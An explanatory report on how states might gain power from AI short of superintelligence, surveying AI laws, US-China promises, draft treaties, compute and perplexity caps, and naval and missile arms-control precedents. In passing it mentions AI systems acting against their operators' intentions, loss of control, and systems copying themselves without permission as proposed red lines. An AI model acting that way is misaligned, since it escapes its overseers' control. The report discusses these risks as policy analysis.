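# Strategic advantage from AI short of superintelligence

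## The argument and the terms it uses

Many governments expect artificial intelligence (AI) to change the balance of power among states. Much of the debate concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Some people fear that nobody could control such a system, and others fear that whoever did control it could rule everyone else. People pay less attention to the possibility that a state might gain great leverage over others from AI well short of superintelligence, without breaking any law or agreement. The United States and China are the most likely to gain such leverage because their companies build the most capable models.

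### Five steps

The argument for taking this possibility seriously runs as follows.

1. Governments and developers set their limits on AI at superintelligence or at catastrophic risk, such as help with building weapons of mass destruction.
2. AI below those limits can add greatly to a state's economic, military and diplomatic power.
3. Rivals cannot match the leading state's gains quickly.
4. The leading state breaks no rule, so its gains trigger no agreed response.
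5. The international order can therefore shift while every state stays within the rules.

Steps 1 and 4 are claims about what agreements contain, which readers can check against the texts. Steps 2 and 3 are forecasts, and the argument needs both to be true. The balance of power stays roughly the same if rivals copy a large gain within months, or if a lead lasts but is in something that adds little to power.

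Analysts disagree about how easily rivals can copy AI breakthroughs, as Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman describe in an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, available as Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Some expect rivals to imitate breakthroughs fast, while others think catching up will become slower and more expensive, which would favor whoever moved first. Other Chinese labs needed only months to build on the innovations of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and release competitive models, according to the Modern War Institute, a research center at the US Military Academy. The institute concludes that when nobody can monopolize the ideas, the contest shifts to who has the physical infrastructure and skilled people to implement them. A lead can therefore last even if ideas spread quickly, provided that computing power is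 scarcer than knowledge.

Step 4 means only that rivals who feel threatened have no response that the parties agreed on in advance, with a trigger that both sides recognize. They can still respond with tariffs, sabotage or AI programs of their own.

### What the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most cognitive tasks about as well as skilled people, but definitions vary. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, CNAS's Jacob Stokes requires human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd's essay on work at the research organization RAND, also counts superhuman performance as AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), defines AGI as AI that can automate most of the tasks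 people now perform. A system that matched skilled people on many separate tasks but could replace few workers might meet Stokes's definition but not the one based on automation.

Definitions of superintelligence also vary. Amadori and colleagues report usages that range from surpassing the brightest human minds in every domain to surpassing the combined intelligence of humanity. *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of a White House economic report, sets a much lower threshold, counting a "mere" AGI as superintelligent if it can perform all human tasks at computer speed.

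How much AI a limit on superintelligence would still allow depends on how the term is defined. If AGI at computer speed counts as superintelligence, a ban on superintelligence covers it too, and the argument applies only to weaker or narrower systems. If superintelligence has to outdo all of humanity together, a state could run millions of expert-level AI workers without breaking the limit. Diplomacy has made the term even less clear. In September 2026 the White House said that President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The two leaders discussed superintelligence again in November without defining it specifically, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*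 (2026). A promise that uses "super intelligence" this loosely might cover an ordinary chatbot or no existing system at all.

"Pre-superintelligence AI" is a safer term for the systems at issue because it avoids a dispute over when AGI has arrived. It covers everything below superintelligence, including today's agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own), specialized military systems and early AGI. Mitre and Predd think the AGI threshold may be unknowable, and they expect increasingly advanced AI to transform economies and militaries whether or not a company has crossed it.

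The argument uses two kinds of limit. A formal threshold is a measurable line in a law or agreement that triggers a duty or a ban, such as an amount of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). A red line is a capability or use that states or developers agree must not occur, whether or not anyone can measure it. Amadori and colleagues quote a red line proposed by a group of experts who met in Beijing in 2024, which is that no AI system should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. The proposal gives no numerical value for "substantially". A small specialized model could cross this red line while staying under every compute threshold, and a very large model could exceed a compute threshold without doing anything that people regard as dangerous.

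In this argument, the gray zone is the range of AI capability and use that breaks no agreed limit but could still shift the balance of power. Security scholars already use the phrase for coercion that stops short of war, such as sabotage that a government denies or harassment of another country's fishing boats. The two senses can overlap, as when a state uses a permitted AI system to run a covert influence campaign. But a state whose economy grows faster because it uses AI well may be well within the gray zone in this argument's sense without coercing anyone.

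### The contest in December 2026

Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution, writing in November in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put US frontier labs six to nine months ahead of their Chinese counterparts and gave the United States roughly seven times China's computing capacity. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google all aim to build AGI or superintelligence, according to the White House chapter. China's position is less clear. Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley. Talks between the two governments have moved quickly. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May, agreed in September to set up an AI safety channel, and agreed on "minimum guardrails" when they met in Shenzhen on November 19. A day later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions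 that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But Washington tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described the disputes over chips and export controls as unresolved.

Bessent's account of the military promise illustrates the gray zone. An army could keep a person in every decision while using AI to prepare ten times as many decisions a day. It would honor the promise, and it might also become much more formidable.

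### Three grades of advantage

People who write about "winning" in AI often mean different things by it. A temporary edge is a lead that rivals can close before the leader has done anything lasting with it. Coercive leverage is the ability to make another state give way on some issues, but not to dominate it. Decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is a lead in technology and other respects large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination." Mateusz quotes this definition in an analysis for the research group Convergence Analysis and points out that advocates of an AI race seldom use Bostrom's term but usually mean much the same thing.

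The American lead in models is good evidence of at least a temporary edge, but it does not show coercive leverage. The United States went into the Shenzhen summit with better models and far more computing power, yet the main technology disputes stayed open. The summit did produce a longer trade truce, more Chinese purchases of American farm goods, and talks on about $60 billion in tariff reductions, but these looked like the results of ordinary bargaining. One summit proves little, since many things besides AI affect such talks. Still, showing leverage would require finding an issue on which Beijing gave way and connecting that concession to the American lead in AI.

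Coercive leverage is poor evidence of a decisive strategic advantage. Mateusz's examples are the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in all three and had ample means to hurt them and press them for concessions, but it failed to secure the political outcomes it wanted. Iraq fits less well than Mateusz allows, because the 2003 invasion removed the government within weeks, though the United States could not settle who would hold power afterward and on what terms. If such a gap in strength was not enough to control one mid-sized country, leverage over China on particular issues would be very weak evidence of control over the world.

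Amadori and colleagues use the name "dominance doctrine" for the view that a lead in AI can become decisive. On this view, AI systems eventually do most of the work of AI research, progress speeds up, and even a small lead grows until nobody can close it. The leader then uses AI to develop weapons that neutralize a rival's defenses cheaply and at little risk. No army in Vietnam or Iraq had such an advantage, so those wars cannot refute the forecast, but they do place the burden of proof on those who make it. The doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues describe it, is about the first actor to build superintelligence. Anyone extending it to weaker systems must argue separately that those systems could also start the self-reinforcing process, or could produce such weapons without it. RAND researchers draw a similar line in economics, where they use "decisive economic advantage" to mean lasting,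 self-reinforcing dominance rather than a head start that fades.

Mateusz also describes the middle ground, in which the United States gains a real but not decisive advantage over China. It might have a privileged bargaining position but still have to compromise, or be able to win a major war but still suffer sizable losses. The five-step argument requires only this kind of advantage. A reader who thinks world domination through AI is a fantasy can still accept that the international order might shift within the rules, because borders, trade terms and alliances can change under pressure far short of domination.

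### From a better model to national power

A state gains little leverage from merely possessing a good model. Stokes centers the CNAS report on this point, arguing that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance because the state would still need to turn it into wealth, power and influence. To make that conversion, Stokes writes, the system must be able to carry out specific valuable tasks at a cost that compares well with other ways of doing them. Stokes adds that the conversion may sometimes prove unworkable. A model that designs an excellent missile is worth little to a country that cannot make the rocket motors, and an AI analyst that costs more to run than a human one will not change an intelligence service much.

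The report then names five mechanisms through which AGI could move power between Washington and Beijing:

- Faster economic growth and greater productive capacity. This is the most general of the five, since a larger economy can pay for nearly everything else.
- Consolidated influence over the global information environment. A state might gain this if people in many countries came to rely on its systems for what they read and learn.
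- New military capabilities.
- Large-scale misalignment or loss of control. Misalignment means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people who built or run them.
- Downstream political effects. Stokes's advice that Washington cushion the social effects of AGI, so that societies hold together, suggests one such effect: a country could weaken at home while its technology advanced.

The list covers losses as well as gains, which matters for any estimate of a leader's advantage. The state that deploys the most AI is also the most exposed to failures of control and to unrest over lost jobs. Stokes stipulates that AGI exists or is imminent, then reasons from history with what the report calls "informed speculation." The mechanisms are therefore possibilities to test, and they are weaker evidence for step 2 than measured effects would be. But at least the first three do not seem to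 depend on full AGI. A government can use narrower systems to raise output, shape what people read or improve its weapons, though the effects would presumably be smaller.

The US government does not own most of the AI it would have to turn into strategic advantage. It invested about $3.3 billion in nondefense AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, according to *The AI Balance of Power*, a study by Adam Segal for the Council on Foreign Relations. A lead held by Anthropic, Google or OpenAI becomes a lead for the government only if officials can buy, borrow or compel the use of the technology, and then reorganize their own agencies around it.

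That last part may be the hardest. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, argues that the United States' shortcomings in military AI are institutional, not technological, and that adversaries with fewer resources make choices that produce more lethal forces than a Western procurement system used to abundance. Part of the evidence is strike data on Russia's Lancet, a drone that circles over an area and then dives onto a target. One weapon's record is weak evidence for ranking whole procurement systems, but the argument does show how a country could have the better model and the weaker force. Jim Mitre also wrote about turning AI innovation into power in an essay for *Foreign Affairs*. A December listing gives the essay as RealClearPolitics' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026), with a one-line summary that describes "America's struggle to convert tech breakthroughs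 into a real lead."

Mitre and Joel Predd had already distinguished a fast route to power from a slow one in a February 2025 RAND paper on five national security problems that AGI would raise. The next month Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, presented the five to a US Senate subcommittee. The fast route is the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon" that gives whoever has it first a large advantage. Mitre's example is an AI system so good at finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's cyberdefenses that it permits a "splendid first cyber strike," after which the victim cannot retaliate in cyberspace. The victim would keep its other means of retaliation, including any nuclear weapons. To illustrate the fast route, Mitre also asked the senators to imagine a lab announcing a model that could do the work of 1 million programmers, each as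 capable as the top 1 percent of human ones.

The slow route is a systemic shift, in which militaries adopt AI at scale and the balance among them changes as a result. Here Mitre relies on the political scientist Michael Horowitz, whose history of military innovation suggests that the ability to adopt a technology matters more than being first to invent it. AI could change whether a hiding force or the one searching for it has the advantage. It could also change whether militaries do better with a few precise weapons or masses of cheap ones, and whether they should command from the center or leave decisions to units in the field. An army that was slow to reorganize could lose ground to one that adapted sooner, even if both had access to equally good models.

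The slow route fits the five-step argument better because it is the route least likely to break a rule. A wonder weapon would probably cross a red line, since Amadori and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI already treat cyberweapons and bioweapons as red lines in their voluntary commitments. A systemic shift consists of thousands of separate improvements in supply, surveillance and planning, and it is hard to imagine a rule that forbids any one of them. But a shift that takes ten years gives rivals ten years to copy it, so this is also the route on which step 3, that rivals cannot catch up quickly, is hardest to defend.

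## What existing and proposed limits on AI forbid and permit

No treaty or best-known AI law limits how capable a state's AI may become. The laws apply mainly to companies, which must assess risks and disclose information. Governments' promises to each other about military AI are brief and don't provide for inspections. Limits that would stop anyone from training a powerful system have only been proposed.

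### Laws with compute thresholds

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Its developer must test the model, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025 and cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. The Act also bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, but it lets companies train models of any size.

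California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. A developer that crosses it and has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. Both laws let a company that publishes and reports on time keep building, and neither restricts what the US armed forces do with a finished model.

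The threshold of 10^26 training operations may already miss much of the frontier. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company used fewer operations than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. California's definition of a frontier model would exclude those models regardless of their capabilities.

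### Exemptions for defense and national security

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems that companies sell or governments use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes," whether or not the user has modified them. A defense ministry can therefore retrain a commercial model to pick targets and use it without having to comply with the Act, though the seller must still meet the Act's ordinary requirements for the civilian version.

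The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, commits its parties to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It needs five ratifications to take effect and binds only the states that ratify it. It does not cover national defense. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law.

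These exemptions are unsurprising, since governments seldom let general technology laws apply to their armies. But because of them, neither instrument would cover the military part of a shift in power, even if every company and ministry involved complied fully.

### Promises and talks about weapons

In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This political statement sets a red line about who decides, but it does not define control or provide for inspections or penalties. Either country may still use AI to watch for missile launches, search for the other's submarines, draw up strike plans and advise the leader who makes the decision. The promise that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described in November 2026 extends the same principle to all military decisions that use AI, and it permits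 similar uses of AI.

Governments have also talked for years about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's decision. These talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties. By the midpoint of the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, 98 states had backed a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the conference decides by consensus, and Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, as Løvold reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument," without settling its content or whether it will be legally binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous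 weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to both American and Russian opposition.

A protocol to the same convention already bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites this ban as a precedent for stopping a dangerous technology early. But blinding lasers were a narrow class of weapon, whereas autonomy can be added to almost any drone, missile or ship. The decision in Geneva forbids nothing for now, and states may build and use autonomous weapons, subject to the ordinary laws of war.

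### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The signatories urged governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, but left governments to choose the lines. The organizers' examples of what governments could prohibit include AI control of nuclear weapons, weapons that kill without meaningful human control, mass surveillance, help with weapons of mass destruction, and systems that copy themselves without permission.

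The call is not binding. With less than four weeks to the deadline, the closest thing to what it asks for may be the "minimum guardrails" that Trump and Xi agreed on in Shenzhen, which involve only two governments. Unlike most of the other proposals, an agreement that adopted all the call's examples would restrict some military uses. A state could still automate its economy, its intelligence analysis and most of its military planning.

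### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty of fifteen articles that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI is a nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The United States and China would lead the treaty, and other states would join later. The draft has no official standing, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

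Article I forbids the parties to develop or deploy superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can say in advance which training run would produce such a system. The working limits therefore lie far below it:

- Below 10^22 operations, anyone may train a model without asking.
- From 10^22 to 10^24 operations, a developer must first submit its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run.
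- Above 10^24 operations, training is illegal.
- For a model that already exists when the agreement takes effect, further training is illegal above 10^23 operations.

These thresholds are strict. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, so the draft would have outlawed it. California's reporting duties begin at a hundred times the compute that MIRI would ban. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but developers cannot confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft limits compute instead, which inspectors can count.

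Counting the computation used in training requires knowing where the chips are. Within 120 days, each party would have to place every cluster with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. This threshold follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so someone hiding one cluster of that size could complete a small training run but would struggle to complete a banned one.

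Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onward. A few companies dominate the supply chain, which makes this easier. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. At declared facilities, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the reported work. They could also restrict the connections between chips to help distinguish running a model from training one. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify.

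The 16-chip limit would be hardest to enforce against small clusters. Scher and colleagues think that data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100, which is still well above the limit.

The draft also restricts research, since better algorithms would let developers build stronger models within the same compute limit. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement lists the main areas: training methods that would greatly raise general capabilities or cut the compute they need, training spread over many locations, more efficient AI chips, and ways of making them. Some work in these areas would need review, and some would be illegal. To check compliance, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. The drafters consider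 this feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

A state could still run the models it already had and build narrow systems for medical diagnosis, scientific discovery or industrial automation. The treaty's technical body could approve safe specialized systems, such as self-driving vehicles, even when their training exceeded 10^24 operations. No article limits how many copies of a permitted model a state may run. Scher and colleagues explain that their framework concentrates on training, and that controls on running models would be more invasive. The closest provision to a limit on copies is a power to cap the total number of AI chips made each year, which they included to stop states from stockpiling chips before leaving the agreement.

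The articles on the use of force let parties enforce the treaty by imposing sanctions on anyone who tries to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, by carrying out targeted cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. Nothing in MIRI's account of the fifteen articles prevents an army from using permitted AI for intelligence, logistics or targeting. As a separate step before the treaty, MIRI suggests a joint American and Chinese promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The main burden on armed forces would be verification. A military data center with more than 16 H100s' worth of chips would count as a covered cluster, and military leaders would presumably object strongly to a rival's inspectors entering it. The draft lets the technical body adapt its methods to sensitive sites.

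The draft treaty would leave a smaller gray zone than a ban on superintelligence alone, because it aims to halt progress before AI can automate AI research. But the size of that zone depends on when the treaty starts, because models that already exist would stay in use, and those of December 2026 can do much more than those of November 2025. Scher and colleagues warned that delay could enlarge the zone. They wrote that if developers had already trained a system that could do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control its use as well as new training.

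### OpenAI's proposal and Kaplan's objections

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed another kind of limit in *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits would apply to "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" and could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The proposal, which is addressed to AI companies, does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as Constantin noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

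Their suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, with lower scores indicating better predictions. A model reads a passage one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. To compute perplexity, researchers take the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, average these logarithms and reverse the sign. This gives log-perplexity, also called loss, and raising *e* to that power gives perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

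Eight days earlier, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for developers to agree on limits that they will not cross until they have better ways to understand and monitor AI. He regards training a better predictor as the process that creates a model's intelligence, which other methods then harness. He expects further "transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity on OpenAI's test reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen about seven times faster. The test text comes from OpenAI's own code, so the figures are less informative about other kinds of text.

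Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. It misses much of what makes models capable, it is easy to game, and a limit based on it would push developers toward more reinforcement learning. Loss is measured in pretraining, the first stage of training, so a lab could obey the limit and put its effort into reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which a model learns from rewards how to do things like solve science problems and write code. That shift would be worse for safety if reinforcement learning brings alignment problems of its own, a concern Lorica attributes to Anthropic in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

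Two OpenAI models illustrate the first drawback. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* looked for the same effect across models whose weights anyone can download. Among those with equal perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier. If this result carried over to the leading labs, which Ivanov is unsure of, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown could well be smaller, since labs would have a strong incentive to move people and chips into whatever the cap didn't limit.

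Developers could also game a perplexity limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would pass any limit. An auditor would catch this trick, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from ordinary design choices. Even honest scores may not be comparable. Davidmanheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token and makes them look closer to a limit. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fix this fairly easily with a shared test. They support the proposal despite its gaps because they think an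 imperfect standard can be improved.

A perplexity limit, which caps how well a model can predict text, might improve safety, but it would not restrict most sources of national power. It would not limit how many copies of a model a government ran or what they did. It would also allow a system that was excellent at guiding drones if that system predicted text poorly.

### Whether any limit restricts one state's lead

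None of these limits restricts how far one state may get ahead of another. The compute thresholds apply to each model separately, so a country with seven times as many chips may train and run seven times as much AI. The rules on human control apply to particular decisions. Altman and Brockman would limit the gap between AI and people rather than the gap between the United States and China.

A cap could still narrow a lead as a side effect, because followers can catch up with a leader that has to stop. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their proposed agreement. But a cap might also preserve the lead. Their draft agreement lets states keep running existing models but forbids large new training runs, so a state that is behind when the agreement takes effect could be legally barred from catching up. States outside the agreement would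 be even worse off, since members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips.

Arms control treaties have addressed relative strength more directly. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fixed the battleship tonnage of Britain, the United States and Japan in a ratio of about 5:5:3, and the 1991 START treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed warheads each. Scher and colleagues cite both treaties as precedents for numerical limits, but their draft does not cap any country's total computing power.

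In the table, "open" means that the limit places no restriction of its own on the activity.

| Limit | Status in December 2026 | Training | Number of copies | Specialized systems | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Open, with safety duties above 10^25 operations | Open | Mostly open; a few banned uses | Exempt |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | California's in force; New York's from January 1, 2027 | Open, with publishing and reporting duties above 10^26 operations | Open | Open | Open |
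| Council of Europe convention | Binds only states that ratify it, once in effect | Open | Open | Open if consistent with human rights | Defense outside its scope |
| US-China promises on human control | Political promises | Open | Open | Open | Open if people remain involved in the decisions |
| UN autonomous weapons talks | No rules written yet | Open | Open | Open | Open, subject to the laws of war |
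| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Proposal | Depends on the lines chosen | Depends on the lines chosen | Closed for some dangerous uses in the organizers' examples | Closed for AI control of nuclear weapons and for killing without human control, in the same examples |
| MIRI draft agreement | Proposal | Closed above 10^24 operations, with exceptions; approval needed from 10^22 | Open on monitored chips; possible cap on chip production | Open for safe, narrow uses | Open on monitored chips |
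| OpenAI's perplexity limit | Proposal; no figure set | Pretraining closed beyond the limit; reinforcement learning open | Open | Open | Open |

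## How a state can gain strength without breaching a limit

Negotiators usually limit things they can count. States can still put money and effort into whatever the limit leaves out. Two twentieth-century arms treaties show what states can gain this way and how long the gains last.

### Cruisers after the Washington Naval Treaty

In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The treaty, reproduced in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), allowed the Americans and the British 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. It set separate tonnage limits for aircraft carriers. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted a smaller fleet because the Americans would have to shrink theirs too, according to the National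 WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

The treaty let a navy build as many cruisers, the lighter and faster ships that guarded trade routes, as it liked, if each displaced no more than 10,000 tons and carried guns no larger than 8 inches. The delegates had also tried to cap the total, but gave up when the dispute grew too heated (Naval Gazing, 2018). Cruisers built to the size limit soon became standard, and sailors called them "treaty cruisers."

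Neither Japan nor the United States had a modern heavy cruiser in 1922. By April 1930 Japan had eight in service and four under construction. The United States, with an economy several times larger, had only two in service because Congress had been slow to pay for them. Japan therefore did better in heavy cruisers, whose number the treaty did not limit, than in battleships, where the treaty allowed it three tons for every five American tons.

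Japan's lead did not last. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, which the powers signed in London that April, capped heavy cruisers at 18 for the United States, 15 for the British Commonwealth and 12 for Japan. American shipyards then built enough for the US Navy to pass Japan's total in 1934.

Britain's admirals wanted seventy cruisers to police the empire. No rule prevented Britain from building that many, but it could not afford them at the full 10,000 tons each, according to a history on Weapons and Warfare. Britain therefore asked for a lower size limit at both the 1927 and 1930 conferences.

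### Warheads under SALT I

In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Interim Agreement* (1972), the part of the SALT I accords that dealt with offensive missiles. For five years neither side could start building new fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, this left the United States with 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union with 1,618. The agreement also capped submarine launchers at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. Article IV let both sides modernize the missiles inside the launchers, and no article limited the number of warheads.

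American engineers had already developed multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. The United States began deploying the Minuteman III, with three warheads, in 1970 and the submarine-launched Poseidon, which could carry ten, in 1971, according to the Naval Submarine League. The number of American launchers stayed the same, while the number of warheads listed in Historical Statistics of the United States almost tripled.

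| American long-range missiles | 1969 | 1972 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 1,710 | 1,710 | 1,710 |
| Warheads | 2,726 | 5,002 | 7,728 |
| Warheads per launcher | 1.6 | 2.9 | 4.5 |

Nearly half of the increase came before the agreement took effect, so the freeze on launchers did not cause that part, and it did not stop the rest.

The United States deliberately left MIRVs out of the agreement because the White House and the Pentagon wanted to keep a technology in which they led. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) takes its title from Gerard Smith, the director of the US arms control agency, who argued for a MIRV ban in 1969. Smith warned Nixon's advisers that if they left a weapon out of the agreement, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels." American negotiators offered a ban in 1970, but they required on-site inspections, which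 they expected Moscow to refuse. National security adviser Henry Kissinger's scientific advisers thought that US intelligence could monitor a ban without inspectors.

Kissinger told senators in June 1972 that the American lead in warheads would survive even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs. By April 1973 he was warning Nixon that unlimited MIRVs might put the United States at a disadvantage. The Soviets tested MIRVs that year and began deploying them in 1974, ending an American monopoly of about four years. They then added about 500 warheads a year to their land-based missiles. The United States still had more strategic warheads when the agreement expired in 1977, but Soviet missiles were larger and could eventually carry more.

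The warhead count also overstated what the Americans had gained. According to *SALT II*, a chapter of the U.S. Department of Defense's official history, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger complained in 1974 that Poseidon's warheads were too small and inaccurate to destroy Soviet missile silos. They could still destroy cities in retaliation, but submarines could already do that before MIRVs.

### More efficient algorithms

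A cap on training compute resembles a cap on launchers, since developers can try to get more out of each permitted operation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly they do so. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability, and then related a model's capability *C* to its training compute *F*:

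*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of *k* comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because Meta had trained the models within each family by the same method at different sizes. The average *k* was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of *e* raised to the power 0.297/0.168, or about six.

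At that rate, a training run at a fixed compute cap matches a run that originally needed six times as much compute after one year, and 36 times as much after two. After two years, a developer held to 10^25 operations could match an original run of 3.6 × 10^26. Regulators would have to divide a threshold by six every year to keep it equally strict.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Estimates across the three Llama families ranged from no gain to fiftyfold a year, which compounds to anywhere from 1 to 2,500 times over two years. The central estimate implies that capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year with compute held fixed, compared with 0.55 for the frontier as a whole, so a strict cap would slow progress by a little under half. GPT-5 scored about 1.05 units above the original GPT-4, and developers would need roughly three and a half years to make the same gain through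 better algorithms alone.

Ho and colleagues also assume that an improvement helps small and large training runs equally, which is often false. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little until training runs grow. A rate of improvement measured while runs were growing may therefore overstate what developers can achieve once a cap stops the growth, especially if the cap is low. Davidson guesses that the distortion is small, given how AI companies probably measure their progress, but that guess concerns whether AI could speed up its own development, not how long a treaty cap would stay effective.

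Researchers also develop better algorithms by running experiments on many chips, and an agreement could restrict both the research and the chips. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict the research directly. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have companies log how they use their chips and then limit the share that goes to making models more capable. In their illustration, that share falls from 66 to 20 percent. They think thorough auditing could keep the error in such figures to about 6 percent. If such a rule cut the yearly gain from better algorithms from sixfold to twofold, then after two years a training run at a fixed compute cap would match a run with 4 times the compute using the original algorithms, instead of 36 times.

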